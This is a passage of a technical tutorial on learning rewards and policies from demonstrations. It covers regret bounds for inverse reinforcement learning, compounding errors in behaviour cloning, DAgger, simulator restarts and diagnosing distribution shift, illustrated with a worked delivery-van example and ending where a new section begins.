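# Learning a reward from demonstrations with bounded regret under distribution shift

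## What the learner is given and what a regret bound promises

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a program learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. The usual alternative is to write a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and let the program search for behaviour with a high total score, but for many tasks nobody can write that rule. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and may drive competently without being able to assign a weight to any of them. Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, give robotics and medicine as further examples.

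Many different rewards could explain the same recorded behaviour. The program may also be used in situations that differ from those in the recordings, which is called distribution shift. A regret bound guarantees that the program's behaviour will score at most a stated amount below the recorded behaviour, even though nobody knows the scoring rule.

### The decision process

The standard model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state (the dynamics), a distribution over start states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its return is the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one received now. The learner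 knows every part of the process except the reward, though it sometimes has to estimate the dynamics too. Instead of the reward, it is given state-action pairs recorded from a demonstrator. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", although the theory doesn't require that much skill.

In a simple example, a van starts at a junction, turns onto either a bypass or a high street, and stays on that road. Doko and colleagues use a process with the same structure, which has three states and one real choice. The demonstrator always takes the bypass, while a learned policy takes each road with probability 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, γ is 0.5 here, compared with 0.99 in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments.

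The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. The demonstrator is at the junction once, at time 0, which counts 1. It is on the bypass at every later step, which counts ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The entries always add up to 1/(1−γ), here 2. The return is the sum, over all states and actions, of occupancy times reward, so a policy's occupancy measure is enough to work out its return under any reward. Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), multiply the occupancy by 1−γ so that it sums to 1. This matters when comparing bounds, because at γ = 0.99 a regret of 0.05 on the normalised scale is a regret of 5 on the unnormalised one.

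Real tasks have too many states to give each its own reward, so designers describe states by features. In the van example, the features are a speed score, which is 0.6 on the bypass and 0 elsewhere, and a pedestrian score, which is 1 on the high street and 0 elsewhere. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature along its trips.

| | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Gap |
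|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy: junction, turn to bypass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occupancy: junction, turn to high street | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Occupancy: on the bypass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occupancy: on the high street | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature expectation: speed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Feature expectation: pedestrians | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning learns the map from state to action by supervised learning, with recorded states as inputs and recorded actions as labels. It involves no reward. It is the simplest approach, but small inaccuracies compound over time, as *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) observes.

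Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the observed behaviour, and a planning algorithm then computes a policy for that reward. Inferring a reward can help because it also applies in places where nobody gave a demonstration. For example, a penalty for hitting pedestrians inferred at one junction also applies at the next. Abbeel and Ng note that replaying a demonstrator's path would be useless on a highway, since the traffic is different every time. However, the planner requires the dynamics, and the designer must choose which features the reward uses.

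### Regret, suboptimality and reward error

Regret relative to the demonstrator is the demonstrator's return minus the learned policy's return, both measured under the same reward, start states and dynamics. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the van's two features, with weight 0.5 on speed and −0.5 on pedestrians. The demonstrator's return is then 0.3 and the coin-tosser's is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.1, so the coin-tosser's regret is 0.4.

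Regret relative to the optimal policy is a different quantity, which Kim and colleagues call suboptimality. Suppose the van sells ice cream and pedestrians are customers, with weights (0, 1). The demonstrator now earns 0 and the coin-tosser 0.5, so regret relative to the demonstrator is −0.5: the learner has done better than its teacher. Yet a van that always took the high street would earn 1, and against that policy the coin-tosser loses 0.5. In general,

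loss against the best policy = demonstrator's loss against the best policy + regret relative to the demonstrator.

An accurate reward is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. Suppose that the driver's true weights are (0, −1), a pure dislike of pedestrians, and that the learner infers (1, 0), a pure liking for speed. The inferred weights are wrong on both features, but the best policy under them is still to take the bypass, which has zero regret. Conversely, if the inferred reward is off by at most ε in every state and action, each policy's return is off by at most ε/(1−γ), and a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward has regret of at most 2ε/(1−γ). Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their guarantee does not depend on recovering the true reward.

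### Why a bound has to cover a whole class of rewards

Reward recovery is a poor target in any case. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified what they called degeneracy: the set is large. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and that the observed policy takes action a₁ everywhere. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, retraces their argument, which leads to the condition that a reward vector R makes this policy optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

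(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values, and the first bracket compares transitions under the observed action with those under the alternative. When R is zero, the left side is zero, so the all-zero reward satisfies the condition for any behaviour. So does any constant reward, since every policy then collects the same total.

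In the van example, always taking the bypass earns 0.6w₁ and always taking the high street earns w₂, so the demonstrator is optimal whenever 0.6w₁ ≥ w₂. Half of all weight pairs satisfy this condition, including (0, 0) and (−0.3, −0.7), the weights of a driver who dislikes speed and dislikes pedestrians more. Recording another thousand trips from the same junction would not rule out any of these pairs.

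Researchers have proposed many criteria for picking one reward from such a set, as *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) recounts. Ng and Russell's heuristic prefers the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. For the van, if the absolute values of the weights may sum to at most 1, this gives (0, −1), whatever the driver's real motive was. Another approach is to assume more about the demonstrator. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that constant rewards no longer explain the observed behavior under maximum-entropy models, which assume that the demonstrator values randomness in its actions as well as reward. This assumption helps only to the extent that people behave that way.

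Neither device gives a guarantee by itself. A learned policy can be optimal for a reward that explains the data and still do badly under the true reward. For example, the all-zero reward explains the data and the high street is optimal under it, but a van on the high street loses 1 if the true weights are (0, −1). A useful bound must therefore hold for every reward that might be the true one. The designer fixes a reward class, the set of rewards assumed to contain the truth, and aims to control the worst-case regret, the largest regret over that class. Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards compatible with the demonstrations, the feasible reward set, and shrinking the class in this way cannot raise the worst case.

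### From feature gaps to regret

The most common class of rewards consists of weighted sums of known features in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Some cap is necessary because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing anyone's behaviour. Without a cap, the worst-case regret would usually be infinite.

Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of policy π. Since return is linear in the reward, the return under weights w is w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + …. Let gᵢ be the demonstrator's expectation of feature i minus the learned policy's. Then

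regret = Σ wᵢgᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ||gᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ |gᵢ|.

The last step holds because the absolute weights sum to at most 1, so the total cannot exceed the largest gap. Some reward in the class also reaches that limit: put the entire weight on the feature with the largest absolute gap and give it the sign of that gap. Hence

worst-case regret = the largest absolute gap in any feature expectation.

Doko and colleagues present this identity as the common core of several earlier methods. It replaces a search over infinitely many unknown rewards with a comparison of k pairs of numbers, one pair for each of the k features.

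The van's gaps are 0.3 and −0.5, so its worst-case regret over the class is 0.5. The reward (0, −1) produces this regret, since (−1)(−0.5) = 0.5. A reward for speed alone gives 0.3, and the even split computed earlier gives 0.4.

The worst case depends on the class of allowed weights as well as on the policies. If the squares of the weights must sum to at most 1, the worst case is the Euclidean length of the gap vector, √(0.09 + 0.25) ≈ 0.58. If each weight may separately be as large as 1, the worst case is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm controls the Euclidean length, which is never smaller than the largest single gap, so it gives a valid but somewhat loose bound for the class above.

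The identity alone does not give a guarantee, for two reasons. The first is that the features may leave something out. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum by up to ε_R in some states, the return of each policy can change by up to ε_R/(1−γ), and the bound grows by 2ε_R/(1−γ). The same term appears in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. For the van, an omission of 0.1 per step adds 0.4 to a bound of 0.5. At γ = 0.99 it would add 20, making the bound nearly useless.

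The other is that nobody observes the demonstrator's feature expectations directly. The learner has an estimate from the recordings, and by the triangle inequality

worst-case regret ≤ (largest error in the estimate) + (largest gap between the estimate and the learned policy).

An optimiser can reduce the second term but not the first, which depends on how many recordings there are and whether their states are representative of the demonstrator's. A learner can therefore match its data perfectly and still have large regret.

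### What a complete guarantee names

Abbeel and Ng's main statistical theorem is an example of a fully stated guarantee. Given enough recorded trajectories, with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy's return is at most ε below the demonstrator's for any true reward in the class. A reader judging such a claim should be able to find the following in it.

- The comparator, here the demonstrator. A bound of the same size against the optimal policy is a stronger promise whenever the demonstrator falls short of the optimum.
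- The reward class: weighted sums of k known features, each feature between 0 and 1, with absolute weights that sum to at most 1.
- The start states. Abbeel and Ng assume that the recordings and the learned policy start from the same distribution. Matching feature expectations from the junction leaves the policy free to do anything on a street that neither policy reaches from there.
- The dynamics, which must be the same in the recordings and in use. If the council closes the bypass, both occupancy measures change and the old figure no longer applies.
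- The probability of failure δ, which is the chance that the recorded trips happened to be a freakish sample.

This last item applies to the average over trips, not to each trip, because return and regret are both averages. Under weights (0, −1), the coin-tossing van has a regret of 0.5 because half of its trips lose nothing and half lose 1. A designer who worries about the bad trips needs to bound something other than expected return.

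### When the demonstrator is poor

Suppose now that the demonstrator takes the high street on every trip, the true weights are (0, −1), and the learner copies the demonstrator exactly. All the gaps are zero, so worst-case regret relative to the demonstrator is zero. The van still loses 1 compared with taking the bypass, which is the largest loss that any reward in the class allows. Syed and Schapire write that a learner guaranteed to match the demonstrator will do almost as well "but also almost as badly".

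In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes, trying to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned from the recording. The collision feature was 0.1167 in the demonstration and 0.1332 under the learned policy, compared with 0.0000 and 0.0001 when the demonstrator drove carefully. If the reward only penalizes collisions, the learned policy's regret is under 0.02, because the demonstrator collides nearly as often. Among the six features that Abbeel and Ng print, the largest gap is in the use of the middle lane (0.4667 against 0.3196), so by the identity above, the estimated worst-case regret is at least 0.147.

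A regret bound guarantees absolute quality only when combined with a bound on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. If the demonstrator is within 0.2 of the best policy and regret is at most 0.5, the learner is within 0.7 of the best policy. Kim and colleagues require a declared bound on each demonstrator's shortfall. Where nobody can supply one, a regret bound limits only how much worse the learner does than the demonstrator.

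Prior knowledge about the reward can sometimes give a better guarantee. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. Suppose that speed can only be good for the van and pedestrians can only be bad, and that the absolute weights sum to 1. A policy that always takes the bypass then has a worst-case regret of −0.6 against the demonstrator who always takes the high street, so it beats the demonstrator by at least 0.6. If the designer has a sign wrong and pedestrians are actually good because they are customers, with weights (0, 1), the same policy has a regret of 1.

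## Diagnosing the distribution shift and what interaction can repair

The bounds so far assume that the two policies being compared start from the same states under the same dynamics, and that the recordings show where the demonstrator normally goes. When a policy does well on its recordings but badly in use, one of these assumptions has often failed. This can happen in five ways, and each needs a different repair.

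### Five shifts and their checks

The simplest shift is a change in where trips start. Suppose 98 of the van's 100 recorded trips start at the junction and 2 at a depot, and the learned policy has no regret from the junction and a regret of 1 from the depot, so its average regret is 0.02. If the company then starts half its trips at the depot, the average rises to 0.5, although the policy, the reward and the dynamics are the same. The company can check for this by comparing the first states of the recorded trips with those logged in use. If the states have many variables, it can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and test it on held-out trips. Accuracy well above chance means that the start states differ. The company should also check separately for start states that never occur in the recordings, because reweighting the recorded trips can't correct for those.

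The learner's own errors can also lead it to unfamiliar states. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The cloned policy picks up this pattern. In use it brakes once by mistake, which leads it to brake again, and it stays stopped. This breaks supervised learning's basic assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. A designer can check for this by comparing the policy's error rate on held-out recorded states with its error rate on the states it visits when it runs. Measuring the second rate requires somewhere safe to run the policy and someone to say what the demonstrator would have done. Without such labels, the designer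 can still count how many of the visited states resemble nothing in the recordings.

Demonstrations do not always show how often the demonstrator normally visits each state. On-policy demonstrations record actions at states the demonstrator reached by its own behaviour, while off-policy demonstrations record them at states chosen in some other way. If an instructor records 50 ordinary trips and 50 skid recoveries, behaviour cloning can still learn from the recorded actions, which are all correct. But a method that matches feature expectations assumes that frequencies in the data estimate the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Its estimate would be that the instructor skids on half of all trips, and it would look for a policy that does the same. Checking this assumption starts with finding out how the data were collected and testing whether each record's next state is the state of the following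 record. The test detects isolated state-action pairs but misses complete trips that began in staged situations. Where the dynamics are known, a further check is to run a cloned policy from ordinary start states and compare its visits with the recorded frequencies.

The dynamics can also change, even where the states are familiar. Meeting more ice than before changes the van's states, but if its worn tyres make it skid on roads it used to grip, the dynamics have changed. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that wear and manufacturing differences can make the dynamics differ even between robots of the same model. One can check for this by fitting a model to the recordings that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then testing whether its errors grow on transitions logged in use. The comparison should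 cover only state-action pairs that are common in both sets, because the model can also fail where it has seen too few examples.

Finally, the demonstrator may have used information that nobody recorded. A driver at a junction may respond to a hand gesture that the vehicle's sensors don't capture, and a doctor may act on an impression that never enters the chart. Cloning and IRL both assume that the recorded state contains everything the demonstrator's action depends on. One check is to find nearly identical recorded states with different actions, then test whether something outside the state, such as the time of day or the previous action, predicts which action occurred. This can reveal missing information but can't rule it out, because a hidden cue that always accompanies a recorded one can't be detected from the data. The actions may also differ because the demonstrator acts at random.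 Asking the demonstrator directly may help.

Compounding errors and missing information are easy to confuse because both can produce a policy that looks accurate on held-out data and fails in use. De Haan and colleagues attributed failures like the braking car to causal confusion, in which the policy misidentifies what caused the demonstrator's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that those experiments had no hidden cause, since the data included every relevant variable. They blame limited data or a policy class too restricted to represent the demonstrator. They agree that with a truly hidden cause, cloning would do badly even with unlimited data. This suggests another test, which is training on growing shares of the data and with larger models. If the error on held-out recorded states keeps falling, more data will help. If it levels off well above zero, the policy class is still too small,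 the demonstrator is random, or the record is missing information.

### Why copying errors can grow with the square of the horizon

The standard analysis of compounding error uses trips with a fixed length (horizon) of T steps and no discounting. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and regret is the learner's expected total cost minus the demonstrator's. Let εₜ be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator at step t, measured at the states the demonstrator visits, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the trip.

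Until the first disagreement, the learner has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in states that the demonstrator visits. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that, the learner may be somewhere that the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step, which is T − t + 1 steps including the current one. Adding over all steps gives

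regret ≤ Σ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T²ε.

One factor of T in the bound counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts how long a mistake can last. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound and credits it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. This is vacuous, because the total cost of a 100-step trip can't exceed 100. The bound is also tight. A policy that always errs at step 1 and never again on the demonstrator's states has an average error rate of exactly 1%, and if the first error is irreversible, its total cost is 100. If each step instead has an independent 1% chance of error, and every step from the first error onward costs 1, the expected cost is about 37. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower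 error rate. At 0.1%, the expected cost is 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples the cost.

Ross and colleagues also prove a linear bound, by moving the point of handover between two drivers. Suppose the learner drives the first part of a trip and the demonstrator finishes it. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the two would act differently at that step. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action causes when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the trip to the end takes T such moves, so

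regret ≤ uTε′,

where ε′ is the learner's average error rate at the states that the learner itself visits. With u = 1, ε′ = 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 1.

The two bounds use different error rates, and supervised training on recordings controls only ε. The linear bound also requires u to be small. On a wide road, the demonstrator can correct a poor steering movement within a few steps, so u doesn't grow with T. Beside a cliff, one wrong movement can ruin the rest of the trip, so u is close to T and the bound is quadratic again, regardless of who labels the data.

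### When cloning does better than the quadratic bound

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, so enough data drives ε towards zero, leaving no errors to compound. In the hard regime, the class doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy, and the learner reaches states that the demonstrator never visits. The learner then can't avoid quadratic loss in the worst case without further access to the demonstrator.

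Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The learner still can't copy the demonstrator perfectly, but the demonstrator visits every state that the learner visits, and the learner visits none of them more than C times as often. An error rate of ε on the demonstrator's states can then be at most Cε on the learner's states. Substituting this into the linear bound gives

regret ≤ min(TCuε, T²ε).

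For a van with u = 1 and C = 5, the earlier numbers give a bound of 5. If C is 100 or more, the bound returns to 100. A designer with a simulator can estimate the ratio by running the learned policy there, then retrain with more weight on the recorded states that the learner visits more often than the demonstrator did. Retraining changes the policy, which changes the weights, so the designer has to repeat both steps. Spencer and colleagues show that this achieves regret proportional to T without new labels if the estimated ratios are accurate. Reweighting can't help with states missing from the recordings.

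They also found that several standard simulated benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrated trajectories, plain cloning scored 5,349 on a walking task where the demonstrator scored 5,496. On a four-legged "ant" task the gap was larger (3,353 against 4,186), and results varied widely between runs. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about driving, where engineers do observe compounding errors.

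Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, sharpen the analysis of the easy regime. They train with log loss, the sum of log(1/p) over the recorded actions, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the action the demonstrator took. Summed over a trip, this is the log loss of the demonstrator's whole sequence of choices, so minimising it fits whole trajectories as well as individual steps. For a deterministic demonstrator in a finite policy class Π, with n recorded trajectories, they prove that with probability at least 1−δ

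regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total reward. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon.

This result doesn't contradict the T²ε bound, which still holds for any given ε. The proof uses the probability that the learner and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trip. Since they follow the same path until they first disagree, this probability is the same whichever of them is driving, and regret is at most R times this probability. The older argument bounds the probability by T times the error rate per step, which adds a factor of T. Log loss controls the probability directly, at a rate of 1/n.

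The result depends on several conditions. The same parameters must serve every step of the trip. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic dependence returns. If the demonstrator acts randomly, the learner may also need a number of trajectories that grows with T², even with live access to the demonstrator, unless each action has only a limited effect on later reward. In Foster and colleagues' walking and Atari experiments, regret didn't grow with the horizon. But they gave the learner the same network architecture as the demonstrator, which ensured that the policy class contained the demonstrator's policy. A designer who records a human can't be sure that it does.

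Later work suggests that this assumption is the critical one. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies to copy a teacher in tasks where the learner couldn't observe the full state. Cloning did well in an easy walking task but worse with a simulated humanoid and dog, and its loss depended strongly on the horizon. The paper attributes this more to misspecification, meaning that the policy class doesn't contain the teacher's policy, than to a shortage of data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It studies the factor by which the learner does worse than the best policy in its class. Under misspecification, this factor grows with the horizon when the learner uses log loss. A more robust version of the loss can reduce the factor to roughly the horizon, but no objective of the same step-by-step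 kind can reduce it further.

Continuous actions raise a further problem. Two steering angles are almost never exactly equal, so the analysis has to measure how far apart actions are instead of counting disagreements. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that small errors can compound as fast as 2^T. At that rate, a deviation of one millimetre exceeds a kilometre after 20 steps, although a cap on the total cost also caps the loss. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the log-loss analysis suits such tasks poorly, and cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure alone can't remove the exponential growth in the worst case. The walking experiment with log loss used continuous actions, so the worst case isn't typical.

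Many robot systems reduce compounding errors by action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. Deciding only every k steps reduces the number of decisions in a trip from T to T/k, but this helps only if the predictions stay as accurate. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* finds that a policy that acts at every step, but predicts each action from an earlier state, reduces compounding by the same amount, so the benefit doesn't depend on making fewer decisions.

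### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's states

The linear bound requires a low error rate at the states the learner visits, and the direct way to achieve this is to collect labels there. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that does this.

1. Record the demonstrator on some trips and train a cloned policy.
2. Run that policy and note the states that it visits.
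3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train again on the full set, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator may take control for part of each trip, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. For the car at the yellow light, DAgger would add examples where the car has stopped for no reason and the right action is to accelerate.

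DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning. Each round presents a new set of states, and DAgger picks the policy that does best on all the states so far. For suitable losses, its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies must therefore do well on the states it visits itself, and its regret is at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. This error rate may be larger than the ε of plain cloning, because one policy now has to be right both in ordinary states and in those that follow mistakes. If the policy class is too small for both, DAgger has a higher error rate than cloning, but its errors compound less.

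The theory also requires many rounds. With unlimited trips per round, it requires uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of trips per round, the basic analysis requires a number of rounds proportional to u²T²log(1/δ), which for u = 1 and T = 100 steps is 10,000 before constants and the logarithm. Ross and colleagues suggest that a refined analysis would reduce the dependence on T to nearly linear.

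When the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and shares parameters across steps, live labels may not improve how regret grows with the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-state task in which every method, with or without a live demonstrator, has expected regret at least proportional to T/n, even though each mistake is easy to correct. But they also give a two-step task that strongly favours DAgger. The demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, while the second can correct any error in the first. Cloning needs many recordings to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the correction. They call this example somewhat contrived, but it shows a real reason to collect corrections, which is that recovering from a mistake may be easier to learn than avoiding it.

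DAgger is difficult in practice because a person must state what they would do while another driver has control, often quickly and without feeling the effect of their answers. It also lets an unfinished policy act, which may be unsafe outside a simulator. Some variants learn instead from the moments when the person takes over. DAgger's labels are off-policy demonstrations, so a designer can train on them but shouldn't count them when estimating where the demonstrator normally goes.

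DAgger remains a standard repair in robotics, and it can also help with diagnosis. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses the variant HG-DAgger to test the common explanation that executing long action sequences helps mainly by limiting compounding errors. More generally, if corrections at the learner's own states barely improve a policy, compounding error was probably not its main problem.

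### Practising in a simulator

IRL can avoid compounding errors without querying the demonstrator again. The learner runs its current policy in a simulator, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's trips score much better than the learner's. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, then raises the learner's score under that reward, and the two steps repeat. Because the learner trains on its own trips, training includes the full effect that a mistake at step 3 has had by step 100. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting regret as linear in the horizon.

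The drawback is exploration, because the learner may have to try a great many action sequences before it finds one that scores well. Swamy and colleagues show that in the worst case, standard IRL needs a number of interactions proportional to |A|^T just to come within half of the best possible value, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. With 2 actions and 100 steps, this is about 10³⁰.

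Their remedy uses the demonstrations as starting points. Someone who knows a few points on the route through a maze can practise each stretch separately. One of their algorithms works backwards from the end of the trip. It places the learner in a state that the demonstrator visited at the last step and chooses a policy for that step. It then moves one step earlier, tries random actions from the demonstrator's states there, and follows the policies it has already chosen to the end. A second algorithm restarts the learner at random times along the demonstrated trips and produces one policy for all steps. The number of interactions per round is at most proportional to

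T³|A|² log(|Π||F|/δ) / ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidate rewards and ε is now the accuracy of the optimisation.

Restarts raise the regret bound to T²ε, which Swamy and colleagues prove is tight. The learner practises from states that the demonstrator reached, but once deployed, it may make an early mistake that keeps it from reaching them. For the bound to be 1 when T = 100, ε must be 0.0001. With 2 actions, the formula then gives 4 × 10¹⁴ interactions per round before constants and the logarithm. This is far fewer than 10³⁰, but a polynomial guarantee can still require too many interactions to use directly.

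Practice with restarts has the same quadratic bound as cloning but can still do better, because the learner sees the consequences of its actions. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a three-row road, where the reward comes from staying in the top two rows and the demonstrator always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's second-step policy slips down one row 10% of the time and its later policies go straight. Cloning copies the demonstrator by staying in the middle row at the first step, so it loses an expected reward of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 over 100 steps. The backward algorithm has already encountered the slip when it trains the first-step policy, so it moves up at the first step, and a slip then takes it only to the middle row, where it still earns the full reward.

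FILTER combines the two approaches by restarting from a demonstrated state with probability α and otherwise running from the normal start. Its bound is the smaller of T²ε and Tε_RL, where ε_RL is the learner's error when it runs from the normal start. Training on a mixture doesn't guarantee that either error is small. In experiments, FILTER did better than standard IRL and cloning on four of five tasks. An equal mixture worked best for walking tasks, where the learner has to accelerate from rest before it can match the demonstrator's gait. In mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, restarting from demonstrated states every time worked best. These restarts require a simulator that the designer can set to any state, which is rarely possible with a physical vehicle.

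### Learners that cannot do what the demonstrator does

The theory of restarts assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues drop this assumption. A robot may lack a person's joints or sense of touch, and then no amount of data or computation will let it copy the person exactly. Restarting from demonstrated states can then waste effort. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there. A robot might also reach a demonstrated state and be unable to continue, as when an arm brings a peg to a hole but can't insert it.

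The first result, adapted from earlier work, is that without further assumptions, the number of queries needed to find a good policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the learner can ask how valuable each action would be to the demonstrator. A method that compares every pair of policies in the class needs few demonstrations and has regret linear in the horizon. But it requires known dynamics, and comparing every pair is infeasible for classes as large as neural networks.

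Their positive result relies on a quantity that they call the policy completeness error, written ε_Π. Take the demonstrator's states and any reward in the class. Work out how much the current policy could improve if it were free to choose the best action in each state, then how much it could improve using only policies that the learner can represent. The largest difference between the two, over all current policies and rewards, is ε_Π. The learner may fail to copy the demonstrator's actions and still have a small ε_Π, as long as it has other actions that are nearly as good. After n rounds with unlimited demonstrations, their algorithm GUITAR satisfies, up to constants,

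regret ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log|𝓡|/n).

Here H is the horizon, ε is the accuracy of the policy optimisation, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. More computation shrinks the last two terms but not the first, which depends on the task and the policy class.

The misspecification term is linear in H when ε_Π stays constant as H grows. But each step's reward is at most 1, so regret can never exceed H, and the bound is vacuous once ε_Π reaches 1. For a bound near 1 over 100 steps, ε_Π has to be about 0.01 and ε about 0.0001. Nobody can determine ε_Π from the recordings, because it is a maximum over every policy and reward in the two classes.

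The analysis also changes the advice on where to restart. The useful states are those visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. Nobody knows this policy in advance, so the paper suggests adding states from other data the learner could have produced, such as mediocre demonstrations by the same kind of robot. The benefit depends on how well those data cover the states that policy would visit.

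Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this in a maze where a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route for the learner only. GUITAR, which restarted the learner from states on a route open to it, was the only interactive method that solved the task. In other tasks they changed the dynamics by altering the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges. The learner's body then couldn't take up the demonstrator's positions, so restarting from demonstrated states was impossible. Restarting from achievable states sped up learning compared with standard IRL, and cloning did poorly throughout. These main experiments took their extra states from the best achievable policy, which is more help than a designer would normally have. The theory also doesn't account for whether any policy could recover from a mistake, so it doesn't capture tasks where recovery is impossible, such as driving beside a cliff.

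### Choosing a method from the diagnosis

A designer's options depend on the shift and on the available access. "Known dynamics" means that the designer can compute which states any policy would visit. A simulator only lets the designer run policies and observe them, and restarts require a simulator that can also be set to a chosen state. With logs alone, the main option is often pessimism, which steers the policy away from states and actions with little data. For off-policy demonstrations with known dynamics, the ROIL method of Doko and colleagues minimises the worst-case regret over every demonstrator consistent with the recorded actions. If the checks find several shifts, the method has to suit all of them. For example, DAgger in an outdated simulator would give the learner accurate labels for the wrong states.

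| Diagnosed shift | Logs only | Known dynamics | Simulator | Live demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start states differ | Reweight trips if the recordings cover the new starts; otherwise pessimism | Infer a reward and plan from the new starts | IRL with practice from the new starts | Record trips from the new starts |
| Learner's own errors | Cloning with log loss and a broad policy class; pessimism | Occupancy matching | IRL, with some restarts from demonstrated states that the learner can reach | DAgger, if mistakes are recoverable |
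| Off-policy demonstrations | Cloning, without treating data frequencies as visits | Minimise regret over all consistent demonstrators | Use the recorded states for restarts, not as a target for matching | Record complete, ordinary trips |
| Dynamics change | No guarantee without data on the new dynamics | Infer a reward and plan under the new dynamics | IRL in a simulator of the new dynamics, with restarts from achievable states | New demonstrations or DAgger under the new dynamics |
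| Unrecorded information | More of the same data will not help; add the missing variable if another log holds it | Add the missing variable to the model | IRL limited to the inputs available in use, accepting some unavoidable loss | Ask what the demonstrator used and record it, then collect new data |

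## Matching the demonstrator's visits when the data are representative

Occupancy-matching methods suit a designer who knows the dynamics and has recorded complete, ordinary trips, because they then bound regret over a whole class of rewards. If the demonstrations are off-policy, these methods can return a bad policy even when every recorded action is correct.

### The problem these methods share

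The designer first estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations by adding up the discounted features along each trip and averaging the totals. Each recording must end, so its total leaves out the features of later steps. Abbeel and Ng calculate that stopping after log_γ(ε(1−γ)) steps changes a total by at most ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is about 690 steps.

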